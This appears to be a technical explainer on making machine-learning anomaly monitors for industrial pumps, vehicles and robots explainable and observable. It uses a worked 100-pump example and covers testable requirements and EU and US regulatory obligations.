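# Explainability and observability of machine-learning monitors for industrial and autonomous systems

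## What a machine-learning monitor does and how it can fail

A machine-learning monitor is a model that tracks readings from a machine and signals when something seems wrong. The term also includes the data feed that supplies the readings, the threshold at which the model's output triggers an alarm, and the path that carries the alarm to a person. The monitored system is the machine being tracked, whether a pump, a turbine, a water plant, a vehicle or a robot. The operator is the person on duty who receives the alarm and must decide what to do.

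Engineers use learned models for this work because fixed limits on single readings miss faults that show only in a combination of readings. A bearing temperature of 70 °C may be ordinary at full load in summer but worrying at half load in winter, and a model that has learned how the readings usually move together can tell the two cases apart. However, an alarm from a learned model often needs explaining, unlike one that fires whenever the temperature exceeds 80 °C. The model can also stop fitting the machine without anyone noticing. Anyone who relies on such a monitor therefore needs to know why it raised a particular alarm and whether it is still able to raise alarms.

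The example used throughout is an invented plant with 100 cooling-water pumps, each with four sensors, for vibration, bearing temperature, motor current and flow. The monitor reads every sensor once a second and scores every pump once an hour, which makes 1.44 million readings an hour and 2,400 scores a day. The example closely resembles a real system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a circulating water system there with six motor-driven pumps, whose sensors record vibration, motor current and several temperatures.

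### From sensor to operator

The vibration sensor on pump 37 produces a voltage. The data feed converts the voltage to a number, timestamps it and sends it to the historian, the plant's database of past readings. Software then cleans the number and aligns it with the other three readings from the same pump. The model computes an expected value for each reading. A scoring step compares the expected values with the observed ones and produces the anomaly score, a single number that measures how far apart they are. If the score exceeds the threshold, the monitor sends an alarm to the control-room display. The operator reads the alarm and sends a technician, switches to a standby pump, or decides to wait. On a vehicle or robot, the alarm may go to a fallback system instead, because no person could respond in time.

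Any step in this path can fail, and a failure near the start is hard to detect at the end. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and notes that errors in data preparation can pass undetected into otherwise working models. None of the sources covered the whole path.

The path also crosses several layers of a plant's control system. The Purdue model is a standard way of ranking industrial equipment by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places uses of AI on this model.

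| Level | Equipment | Use of learned models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the readings |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies on the spot |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator displays for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians | Maintenance predictions from accumulated data |
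| 4–5 | Business networks | Analysis of exported data; large language models typically sit here |

The pump monitor would run at Level 3, take its readings from Level 0 through the historian, and send its alarms to a display at Level 2. A model inside a Level 1 controller would have fewer links that could fail, but it would also have less computing power and less historical data.

### How the monitor computes a score

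Most plants have years of data from healthy machines and very little from broken ones. At Salem, Walker and colleagues had records from 2009 to 2020, in which some faults occurred only once. Engineers therefore commonly train a model on normal operation alone to predict each reading, and then treat a large prediction error as a sign that the machine has changed.

There are two main versions. In the first, the model forecasts the next reading from a window of recent ones. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested this version on water-treatment and chemical-process data. In the second, the model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a window of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the window from them. It does this well when the window resembles its training data and badly otherwise. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS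 with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder that compresses ten operating cycles of a simulated jet engine into four numbers. Both versions usually finish by squaring the errors and averaging them.

For the pumps, the monitor averages each sensor's readings over the hour, subtracts the value that the model predicted, and divides by the standard deviation of that difference in normal operation. The division puts millimetres per second and degrees Celsius on one scale. With $e_i$ for the resulting error of sensor $i$ and $n$ for the number of sensors,

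$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2$$

Suppose pump 37 shows errors of 3 for vibration, 1 for bearing temperature, 0.5 for motor current and 0.5 for flow. The squares of these errors are 9, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and their mean is 2.625. This is above the threshold of 2, so the monitor raises an alarm. A healthy pump scores about 1 on average, because the monitor measures each error relative to its normal spread.

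Squaring gives large errors most of the weight. Vibration accounts for 9 of the 10.5 points here, or 86%. If the monitor averaged the absolute errors, the score would be 1.25 (judged against a different threshold) and vibration would account for 60% of it. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) uses absolute errors, on the grounds that they keep the sensor's physical units and react less to occasional spikes.

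Averaging can also hide a fault that affects only one sensor. If three of the pump's sensors read exactly as predicted, the fourth must be more than 2.83 standard deviations from its predicted value before the score passes 2. With forty sensors in the average, it would have to be nearly 9 standard deviations away. Fung and colleagues describe a similar case in a water-treatment plant where the operators had falsified one chemical sensor's readings. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted to the false value and the total error had grown.

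The threshold of 2 is a round figure chosen to simplify the arithmetic. In practice, engineers set the threshold from the scores of healthy machines. Fung and colleagues put it at the 99.95th percentile of healthy scores for their neural networks. At 2,400 scores a day, healthy pumps would then trigger about 1.2 alarms a day, provided they keep behaving as they did when the engineers set the threshold. Sánchez and colleagues use the mean healthy score plus a multiple of its standard deviation, for example 2.5. Walker and colleagues used the highest score in their healthy data, so the threshold can be permanently based on one odd hour in the training records.

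Another type of monitor, the fault classifier, sorts readings into known conditions, such as "healthy" or "fouled", and needs labelled examples of each. A remaining-life estimator predicts how many hours or cycles a machine has left, and is trained on data from machines that ran until they failed. A runtime monitor on a vehicle or robot checks that sensor data are fresh, behaviour is consistent and risk stays below a limit while the machine moves. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that checks on system health alone would pass a robot arm that picks up the wrong cup.

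### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the monitored system has no fault. A missed detection is a fault that raises no alarm. Counting either one requires independent knowledge of the machine's condition, which can be hard to get. If a technician replaces a worn bearing on pump 37 after an alarm and the pump never fails, the alarm was still correct. *Physical AI* notes that for robots, too, an intervention that prevents a failure does not make the earlier alarm false. Evidence of whether an alarm was correct has to come from the inspection or another record of the fault.

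Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 3, the monitor would miss pump 37, which scored 2.625, but would avoid false alarms for the many healthy pumps that occasionally score between 2 and 3.

Because faults are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. On the simplest of their four sets of simulated engines, Sánchez and colleagues flagged 98% of the degraded windows and only 3.4% of the healthy ones, but only 0.8% of all windows were degraded. In 10,000 windows, that makes roughly 78 correct alarms and 337 false ones, so about four alarms in five are false. The test labels were also a convention, which counted the last 10% of each engine's life as degraded whatever the engine's actual state. Sánchez and colleagues accept the false alarms because they intend the monitor as a first screen before expert review, and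 because a missed engine fault costs far more than an unnecessary inspection. That is a fair argument for an airline's maintenance office but a weak one for a control room, where a 3.4% rate on the pumps would give an operator about 82 false alarms a day, or one every 18 minutes. CISA asks plant owners to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones.

A partial remedy, proposed by Sánchez and colleagues, is to raise an alarm only after five high scores in a row. This would filter out brief glitches, but for pumps scored hourly it would also delay every true alarm by four hours.

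### Explainability, observability and transparency

Explainability is how far a person can find out why the monitor gave a particular output. Observability is how far a person can tell, from what the monitor emits, whether it is working and what state it is in. The term comes from software engineering, and *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to measure and understand a system's behaviour during operation. Transparency is broader than either. CISA uses the word for openness about how the whole system was developed and how it runs, and uses "explainability" for the reasoning behind individual decisions.

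For pump 37, an explanation would begin by stating that vibration accounts for 86% of the score. Observability would come from information such as the time of each sensor's last reading, the number of pumps scored in the past hour, and the current threshold. Transparency would mean that the plant can find out which months of data the supplier used to train the model and who chose the threshold. A monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might explain each alarm in detail but not show on its display that it scored only 60 of the 100 pumps in the last hour.

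The terminology of explainability is not settled. Fung and colleagues use "explanation" only for understanding how a model behaves in general, and "attribution" for identifying the inputs behind one output. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes its technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 as covering approaches to explainability and interpretability for a range of stakeholders. A contract or specification that uses any of these terms should define them.

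There are two ways to get an explanation. One is to use an interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow, such as a short set of rules or a physical equation. An equation for a pump might relate flow to motor current, and the alarm would then read "flow is 12% below what this current should deliver." Fung and colleagues judge that monitors built on physical equations need attributions less, though the engineers who build them must understand the process well.

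The other route is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. The most common kind for monitors is attribution, which gives each input, here each sensor, a share of the responsibility for the output. The 86% for vibration is about the simplest kind of attribution, since it uses only errors the monitor has already computed. It shows the operator which readings departed from the prediction, but not why the network predicted a lower vibration or which part is broken. The sensor with the largest error may also be some distance from the cause, as with the falsified chemical sensor, where the alarm came only after the rest of the plant had reacted.

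### Two kinds of silent failure

A monitor fails silently when it loses its ability to warn and gives no sign of the loss. A good monitor also raises no alarms most of the time, so the silence looks like a sign that the system is healthy. Unlike a missed detection, a silent failure lasts, and every fault that occurs during it may go unreported. Silent failures take two forms, and a check that reveals one can miss the other.

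In the first form, the monitor has stopped. The scoring program may have crashed, the link to the historian may be down, or the alarm server may have stopped passing messages on, as happened at an Ohio utility before the North American blackout of August 2003. The display shows no alarms for any of the 100 pumps, just as it would if they were all working normally. Missing output, such as hourly scores that did not arrive, reveals this failure.

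In the second form of failure, the monitor keeps running but no longer detects faults. Scores arrive on time and look normal. Suppose the vibration sensor on pump 37 sticks at the value the model expects. The pump is as worn as before, but the vibration error is now 0, and the score drops from 2.625 to 0.375, which is lower than a healthy pump's score.

Drift can cause the same failure more slowly. Drift is a change over time in the monitored system or its data that makes the monitor's training data unrepresentative. It often shows first as false alarms, and the natural response is to retrain the model on recent readings. If those readings include months of gradual bearing wear, the model learns to treat the wear as normal. If retraining halved pump 37's vibration error to 1.5, the pump would score 0.94 and the monitor would raise no alarm.

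The blind spot may also be there from the start. At Salem, Walker and colleagues trained an autoencoder on healthy data only and tested it on two known types of fault. It had moderate success detecting fouling, in which grass, debris and marine life from the river block the water's path, but it missed every fault in the pump's diffuser, the part that slows the water as it leaves the impeller. An operator could not have learned this from the monitor's routine output. Walker and colleagues found it because they had records of real diffuser faults to run through the model.

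Leest and colleagues write that machine-learning systems in production fail by making wrong decisions rather than by crashing, and Naveed and colleagues note that such a system can stay available and return valid responses while its performance declines. Ordinary checks on uptime and response time therefore miss this decline. Monitoring of input data also seems limited. Of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held with 37 practitioners, only one reported recording how fresh its stored input data were. Six of the seven groups came from banking, finance and e-commerce, so industrial plants may do better or worse. Monitoring methods have also had little testing. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a way to monitor a deployed model, 45 report no formal evaluation and nine report one in live production.

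## Writing the requirements for operators, engineers, auditors and regulators

Before building or buying a monitor, a plant has to decide how well the monitor must explain its alarms and how clearly it must show its own condition. A requirement such as "as well as possible" gives a supplier no target and can't be tested at acceptance. Better requirements start from the people who will use the monitor, because each has a particular decision to make in a limited time. Laws, standards and official guidance add further demands, though few contain numbers. All the pump figures below are illustrative.

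### Decisions and the time available for them

| Person | Decision | Time available | What the monitor must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Send a technician, switch to a standby pump, or wait | Minutes | The pump, the sensors furthest from their predicted values, the time left to act, and whether the monitor itself is working |
| Maintenance engineer | Which part to inspect, and when | Hours to days | Each sensor's error over recent weeks, and the results of earlier inspections |
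| Model developer | Whether to retrain the model, move the threshold or repair the data feed | Days to weeks | Inputs, scores, model version, and the confirmed cause of each alarm |
| Safety assessor | Whether the plant may rely on the monitor, and for which faults | Weeks, before start-up and after each major change | Missed detections for each type of fault, the number of tests behind them, and the known ways the monitor fails |
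| Investigator | What the monitor reported, and what people could have known | Months after the event | The scores, threshold and model version in force at the time |

Operators, engineers, auditors and regulators rarely need the same information. When the monitor raises an alarm on pump 37, the operator benefits from seeing that vibration accounts for 86% of the score. A safety assessor can do little with that figure and needs to know which faults the monitor misses, such as the diffuser faults that the autoencoder at Salem never detected.

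The time available also limits how slowly the monitor may react. If $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the first measurable sign of a fault to actual damage, then

$$t_{\text{detect}} \le t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{decide}} - t_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose a worn bearing takes 72 hours to go from the first measurable rise in vibration to seizure. The engineer may need 8 hours to decide, because the alarm can come at night, and the technicians need 36 hours to get and fit the part. That leaves 28 hours for detection. An hourly score is fast enough, even if the monitor raises an alarm only after five high scores in a row.

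A blocked inlet leaves much less time. If the pump overheats 20 minutes after the flow stops, and the operator needs 7 minutes to decide and start the standby pump, the monitor must raise the alarm within 13 minutes. Its next hourly score could come almost an hour after the blockage, and a better model or clearer explanation would not fix that delay. The plant would need more frequent scoring or, more simply, a low-flow trip, a fixed rule in a local controller that stops the pump when flow falls below a limit.

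Operators' attention similarly limits how many false alarms are acceptable. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate and the control room can spare an hour a day, the monitor may raise at most six alarms a day, or 0.25% of its 2,400 daily scores.

### Specifying each monitored condition

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically on the output of learned models, lists what a specification should name for each monitored condition. The items are the assumption or limit at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold or rule that shows the assumption no longer holds, the response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event. The list also suits pumps. It is engineering advice, not an experimental result, but filling it in quickly exposes gaps. The examples below apply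 it to one fault in the pumps and one in the monitor.

| Item | Bearing wear | Coverage of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Vibration stays near the value the model predicts for the current load | The monitor scores all 100 pumps every hour |
| Signal and update rate | Anomaly score from four sensors, hourly | Time of each pump's last score, checked every minute |
| Threshold | Score above 2 | No score for two hours |
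| Response and deadline | Operator acknowledges within 15 minutes; technician takes a hand-held vibration reading within 8 hours | Display marks the pump as unmonitored within 5 minutes; technician inspects it every 4 hours until scoring resumes |
| Authority | Shift supervisor may switch pumps; maintenance engineer closes the alarm after inspection | Shift supervisor may take the monitor out of service; model developer may return it to service |

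The deadline matters because, as the survey notes, detecting an anomaly is ineffective once it is too late to intervene safely. The row on authority is needed because if a control-room operator and a maintenance engineer both see the alarm on pump 37 and nobody has settled who should respond, each may expect the other to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends recording, for every transfer of control, who took over, when, and on what information.

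The right-hand column is there because monitors fail too. The survey lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and alert overload as types of failure, and recommends that designers specify how the monitor behaves in each case. North American grid operators already work under a similar rule for failed alarm processors. The survey also recommends that local protection keep working when the central monitor stops, which is another reason to put the low-flow trip in a local controller.

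A specification should also list the changes that invalidate earlier test results. For robots, the survey lists retrained models, new firmware, replaced or recalibrated sensors, network changes and new users. It recommends targeted tests for small changes and a renewed evaluation for large ones. If technicians fit a different make of vibration sensor to pump 37, the plant could repeat only the tests that involve that sensor. A retrained model would need all the tests again, since it may have learned to treat wear as normal. The survey warns against deploying an update merely because its average performance has improved.

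### Turning wishes into tests

A requirement for explanations should be testable, such as "the faulty sensor is among the first two shown in 90% of seeded faults", rather than "the monitor should explain its alarms". A seeded fault is a known fault, real or simulated, that testers introduce on purpose. The 90% target is less impressive with four sensors, where a random order would put the right one in the first two half the time, than with forty, where a random order would do so only 5% of the time. "Faulty sensor" is ambiguous because the fault may not be in a sensor at all, as with a worn bearing. Before each test, the testers should therefore write down which sensor they expect to see, for example vibration for a simulated bearing fault.

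The requirement must also state the number of tests. If the monitor passes 36 of 40 tests, its observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, it must pass 29 of 29 tests, or at least 45 of 46. These figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the faults the plant will meet. Twenty-nine versions of one bearing fault are weaker evidence than they appear. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated test cases by cause, so that nobody mistakes repeated tests of one cause for tests of many.

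"False alarms should be rare" is just as vague, and it appears almost word for word in CISA guidance, in a fictional business case for a monitor on an industrial generator. Its business targets are measurable: warnings 30 days ahead, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. For alarms, the only requirements are that erroneous ones be rare, provide context and remain actionable.

For the pumps, the requirement might become "no more than two false alarms a day over 30 days of operation". This may be too loose, even though it is only 0.08% of scores. Suppose five pumps develop faults that month and the monitor detects four of them. At that limit, the operators receive 60 false alarms and four correct ones, so one alarm in 16 is correct. If the plant wants one in four to be correct, it can allow only 12 false alarms a month, or one every two and a half days.

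A contract that limits false alarms also needs to limit missed detections, because a supplier could otherwise meet the false-alarm limit by raising the threshold. For example, it might require that, at the same threshold, the monitor detects 80% of seeded bearing faults within 28 hours. The contract should specify whether repeated alarms on one pump count once or several times, and how to count an alarm when the inspection is inconclusive. These counting rules can easily change the result by more than the choice of model does.

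A third common wish is that operators always know whether the monitor is working. To check for a monitor that has stopped, testers could disconnect the data feed from ten pumps without warning the shift, and require the display to mark all ten as unmonitored within two hours and five minutes. The plant would also have to repeat the seeded-fault tests during operation, say every three months, to find a monitor that still runs but no longer detects faults.

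### Which outside texts bind

A plant in Europe or North America may encounter the CISA guidance already mentioned and the European Union's AI Act and Machinery Regulation. It may also encounter IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own texts for aircraft.

| Text | Force | Dates |
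|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Published December 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on how the system qualifies |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027; added AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| IEC 61508 | Binding only where a contract, regulator or other rule requires it | Second edition 2010 |
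| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | Published 2024; ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Guidance | Second issue 2024; EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 |

Standards change between editions, so a contract should give the edition as well as the number.

### The CISA guidance

CISA and its partner agencies treat poor explainability as an operational risk. If staff cannot follow how a model reached its output, they find it harder to diagnose errors and audit the system, and the plant may take longer to recover from a fault. The agencies also warn that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators into further mistakes. Operators who rely too heavily on a monitor may miss safety-critical information when the monitor does, and over time they may lose the skill to run the equipment without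 it.

To prevent overreliance, CISA advises plants to train staff to check the monitor's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration reading or their own senses. In the pump specification, the technician makes this check with a hand-held reading. CISA also asks owners to know how many false alarms and missed detections to expect, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional systems. For the pumps, a suitable rule might be to return to fixed vibration limits if the monitor misses two seeded faults in one quarterly test.

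A purchase contract should require suppliers to disclose how their products use AI and to tell the plant if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. It should also state when the operator may switch AI features off. That right is of little use if the plant removed its old fixed-limit alarms when it installed the monitor, because it would have nothing to go back to.

The agencies encourage owners to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but say it is an open question whether these techniques would be adequate for industrial plants. They also note that current international AI standards mostly fit office computing. Owners therefore have to test whether a product's explanation method helps their own staff with their own plant's faults, even if the method is well known.

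CISA states that the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. It can still gain force if a plant copies parts of it into a contract or a regulator refers to it.

### When a monitor is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is legally binding, but its main duties for monitors apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that class. The first is to be a product covered by listed EU product laws, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second is to have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as being a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

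A monitor's status therefore depends mostly on the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider, the company that supplies the system, determines the intended purpose. A system intended solely to assist users or optimise performance has no safety function. However, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that such a system is exempt from the high-risk duties only if its failure poses no health or safety risk.

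Suppose the 100 pumps belong to a waterworks. If the supplier sells the monitor for scheduling bearing replacements and the fixed trips remain in place, the monitor probably fails both tests and stays outside the high-risk class. If the waterworks removes the trips and relies on the same monitor to prevent a dangerous loss of pressure, a failure could endanger people regardless of the supplier's stated purpose, so the monitor could be high-risk. The infrastructure route would not cover a factory that uses identical pumps only to cool its own machines, because it does not supply water to others, though product law still might.

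For the infrastructure route, *Recital 55* of the AI Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components intended solely for cybersecurity do not qualify, so a detector that looks only for intruders on the plant's network is excluded, although an intruder could do as much damage as a failed pump. The exclusion might not cover a monitor that checks physical readings for both falsified data and equipment faults, because cybersecurity is not its only purpose.

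Monitors that only raise alarms are the hardest to classify under the AI Act. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as excluding functions that are merely informative. An alarm only informs a person, yet the European Commission classes a fire-alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because of its direct safety function. An alarm plausibly counts as high-risk when safety depends on someone acting on it, but not when it only helps staff plan maintenance. The draft guidelines cannot settle this, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

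The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. A provider that claims this exemption must still document its reasoning before selling the system, and national authorities can demand this documentation. Plant owners who buy such a monitor would benefit from asking for a copy.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products to 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one pump monitor in November 2027 may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which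 could matter for a municipal waterworks. Since suppliers retrain models regularly, the plant and the supplier should agree in advance which kinds of retraining they will treat as a significant design change.

### Duties for a high-risk monitor

If the pump monitor is high-risk, Articles 12 to 15 of the AI Act apply to its design. Article 12 requires it to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing malfunctions, interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system, which CISA's voluntary advice covers too.

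Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life but sets no minimum. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Diffuser faults are rare enough that a provider could declare "98% accuracy" for a monitor that misses all of them. A buyer should therefore ask for missed detections by fault type, as the safety assessor would.

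Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the plant. The plant must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must also ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative, so a vibration sensor stuck at its predicted value is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

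### Machinery

A pump sold with a built-in monitor may come under the Machinery Regulation, which covers software safety components as well as hardware. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A model that the supplier trains once and freezes may not fit that description.

Before the Omnibus, such a monitor could have faced both the Machinery Regulation and the full high-risk duties of the AI Act. The European Union has now removed most of the overlap, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

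The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a user of machinery might not acquire the AI Act's deployer duties by this route. The relief applies only to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a product, so a monitor that is also a safety component in water supply appears to remain under the AI Act itself, with its earlier date of December 2027. A waterworks that buys pumps with built-in monitors should check both routes.

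### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong. IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as the low-flow trip, by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that acts only occasionally meets SIL 1 if it fails on fewer than one demand in 10, and SIL 2 if it fails on fewer than one in 100.

These grades would make it hard to rely on a learned monitor as a safety function. By the arithmetic used above, the monitor would have to detect 29 faults in a row to support a failure rate below one in 10 with 95% confidence, and 299 in a row to support a rate below one in 100. Real faults are so rare that nearly all of these would have to be simulated, and the assessor would have to judge how realistic they were. Passing these tests would still not be enough, because assessors using IEC 61508 judge software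 mainly by how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. That approach suits a trip with one written rule much better than a network that learned its behaviour from data. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by its role. AI that makes decisions within a safety function receives the most scrutiny, followed by AI that only runs diagnostics within a safety system, then AI outside the safety function that could still influence it, and finally AI separated well enough to have no influence. A pump monitor that only raises maintenance alarms alongside an independent trip could belong in the last group, provided that nobody can switch off the trip because the monitor shows no fault. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, so a supplier cannot truthfully claim that a product complies with it.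 ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set requirements.

For most plants, the practical course is to leave the safety function to conventional equipment and use the learned monitor for earlier warning. This costs little, because the conventional trips usually exist already, and it makes the assessor's job much easier.

### Aviation

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly, through aviation rules. When the Commission writes rules on AI safety components under the EU's civil aviation regulation, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. In 2026 the EU extended that duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and kept the existing aviation authorities and approval procedures. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so an aircraft maker has to look to the resulting aviation rules for its obligations.

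EASA's concept paper has the most developed account of explainability among these texts. It defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. It separates what a pilot or other user needs during operation from what developers, authorities and investigators need before or afterwards, which closely matches the division by role and time used for the pumps. The concept paper is guidance, and the detailed specifications EASA proposed in November 2025 were a draft for consultation.

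### What counts as "sufficiently transparent"

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but sets no measure of what is sufficient. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier could argue that its monitor has none. A supplier that shows the operator four ranked sensors and one that supplies only a long manual could both claim to comply.

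The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26, and standards bodies are still working on the technical standards whose delay led the EU to postpone the duties. Both should add detail, though neither is certain to help with pumps in particular. The other texts use similar language. CISA asks for "adequate transparency", and EASA asks for an appropriate level of detail.

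Article 13 ties transparency to what the deployer can do with the output, which suggests a test. A plant could give ten operators the same twenty past alarms, whose causes later inspections confirmed, and count how often they choose the right next step with and without the explanation. If the explanation makes no difference, it is hard to call the monitor sufficiently transparent for those operators, however much detail it displays. A regulator would not have to accept the plant's pass mark, but the plant would have evidence to show, and the supplier would know before signing the contract what the monitor had to achieve.

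## Choosing a detector whose alarms can be understood

The type of detector limits how much an operator can learn from an alarm. The six designs below are ordered from easiest to hardest to understand. Designs that are easier to understand generally take more process knowledge to build.

### Physical equations

A physics-based detector calculates what one reading should be from the other readings and a known law, and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much. For a pump, the useful power is

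$$P = \rho\, g\, Q\, H$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ is gravity, $Q$ is the flow and $H$ is the head, the height to which the pump could lift the water. A pump that moves 0.2 m³ a second against a head of 20 m does 39 kW of useful work. At 80% efficiency, its motor draws 49 kW. If the current still implies 49 kW but the flow meter reads 0.176 m³/s, the alarm reports a 12% shortfall in flow, and the efficiency has fallen to 70%. The engineer then knows to look for a blockage, a worn impeller or a faulty flow meter.

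Fung and colleagues consider this approach best for systems that closely follow the laws of physics, such as moving robots and power grids. It needs no examples of faults, but it may need extra sensors. The 100 pumps have no pressure sensors, so the engineers would have to assume a constant head, and a drop in the water level at the intake could cause false alarms. The detector also misses any fault under which the equation still holds, such as a worn bearing, which hardly changes the flow until late in its life.

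### Rules and invariants

An invariant is a rule that always holds in normal operation, such as "if the motor is running and the outlet valve is open, flow exceeds 0.15 m³/s". When a rule is broken, the alarm shows which one, so the operator can check it against the gauges. Writing the rules takes process knowledge and engineering time, so researchers have developed ways to extract them from data. Rules miss faults that nobody wrote a rule for and faults that stay just inside every limit.

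One method of learning rules is CORELS, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes. It searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On criminal records from Florida, it produced three rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs.

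The method transfers badly to rare faults. It needs labelled examples of both normal and faulty operation. If only 0.8% of the data are faulty, as in the engine data of Sánchez and colleagues, even a perfect rule could reduce the error by only 0.8 percentage points. At the same $\lambda$, the best list would contain no rules and would never raise an alarm. Engineers would have to lower $\lambda$ or give missed faults more weight.

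### A simple detector on familiar features

A feature is a number that summarises a stretch of readings, such as the day's highest value or its largest jump. The best-documented industrial example here is TAMIS, which Vautier, Caron and colleagues built for the French electricity company EDF and describe in *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026). It checks forecasts of the next day's production rather than the machines. Each forecast has 48 half-hourly values for a quantity such as power output, reservoir volume or flow. An abnormal forecast may mean bad data or an operating problem.

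TAMIS computes 20 features for each daily series. Ten come from a list of 36 proposed by EDF's specialists, from which the developers kept those that contributed most to detecting known anomalies. These include the maximum, the mean, the number of missing values and the jump from the previous day's last value. The other ten come from large public feature libraries. To choose them, the developers injected artificial anomalies into normal data and kept the features that best separated the anomalies from the normal data without duplicating each other.

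Two detectors then compare each feature with three years of history. The first estimates how common the value has been. The second, called ASHES, measures how extreme it is:

$$\text{score} = 0.5^{K-1} - r \times 0.5^{K}$$

$K$ is the value's rank, counted from the nearer end of the history. A new record has $K = 1$, and its $r$ is the old range divided by the new one. Suppose pump 37's daily mean vibration has stayed between 1.1 and 2.9 mm/s for three years and today reaches 3.2. The range grows from 1.8 to 2.1, so $r$ is 0.857 and the score is 0.57. Every new record scores at least 0.5, however small the margin, and the score is 0 for any value outside the ten most extreme.

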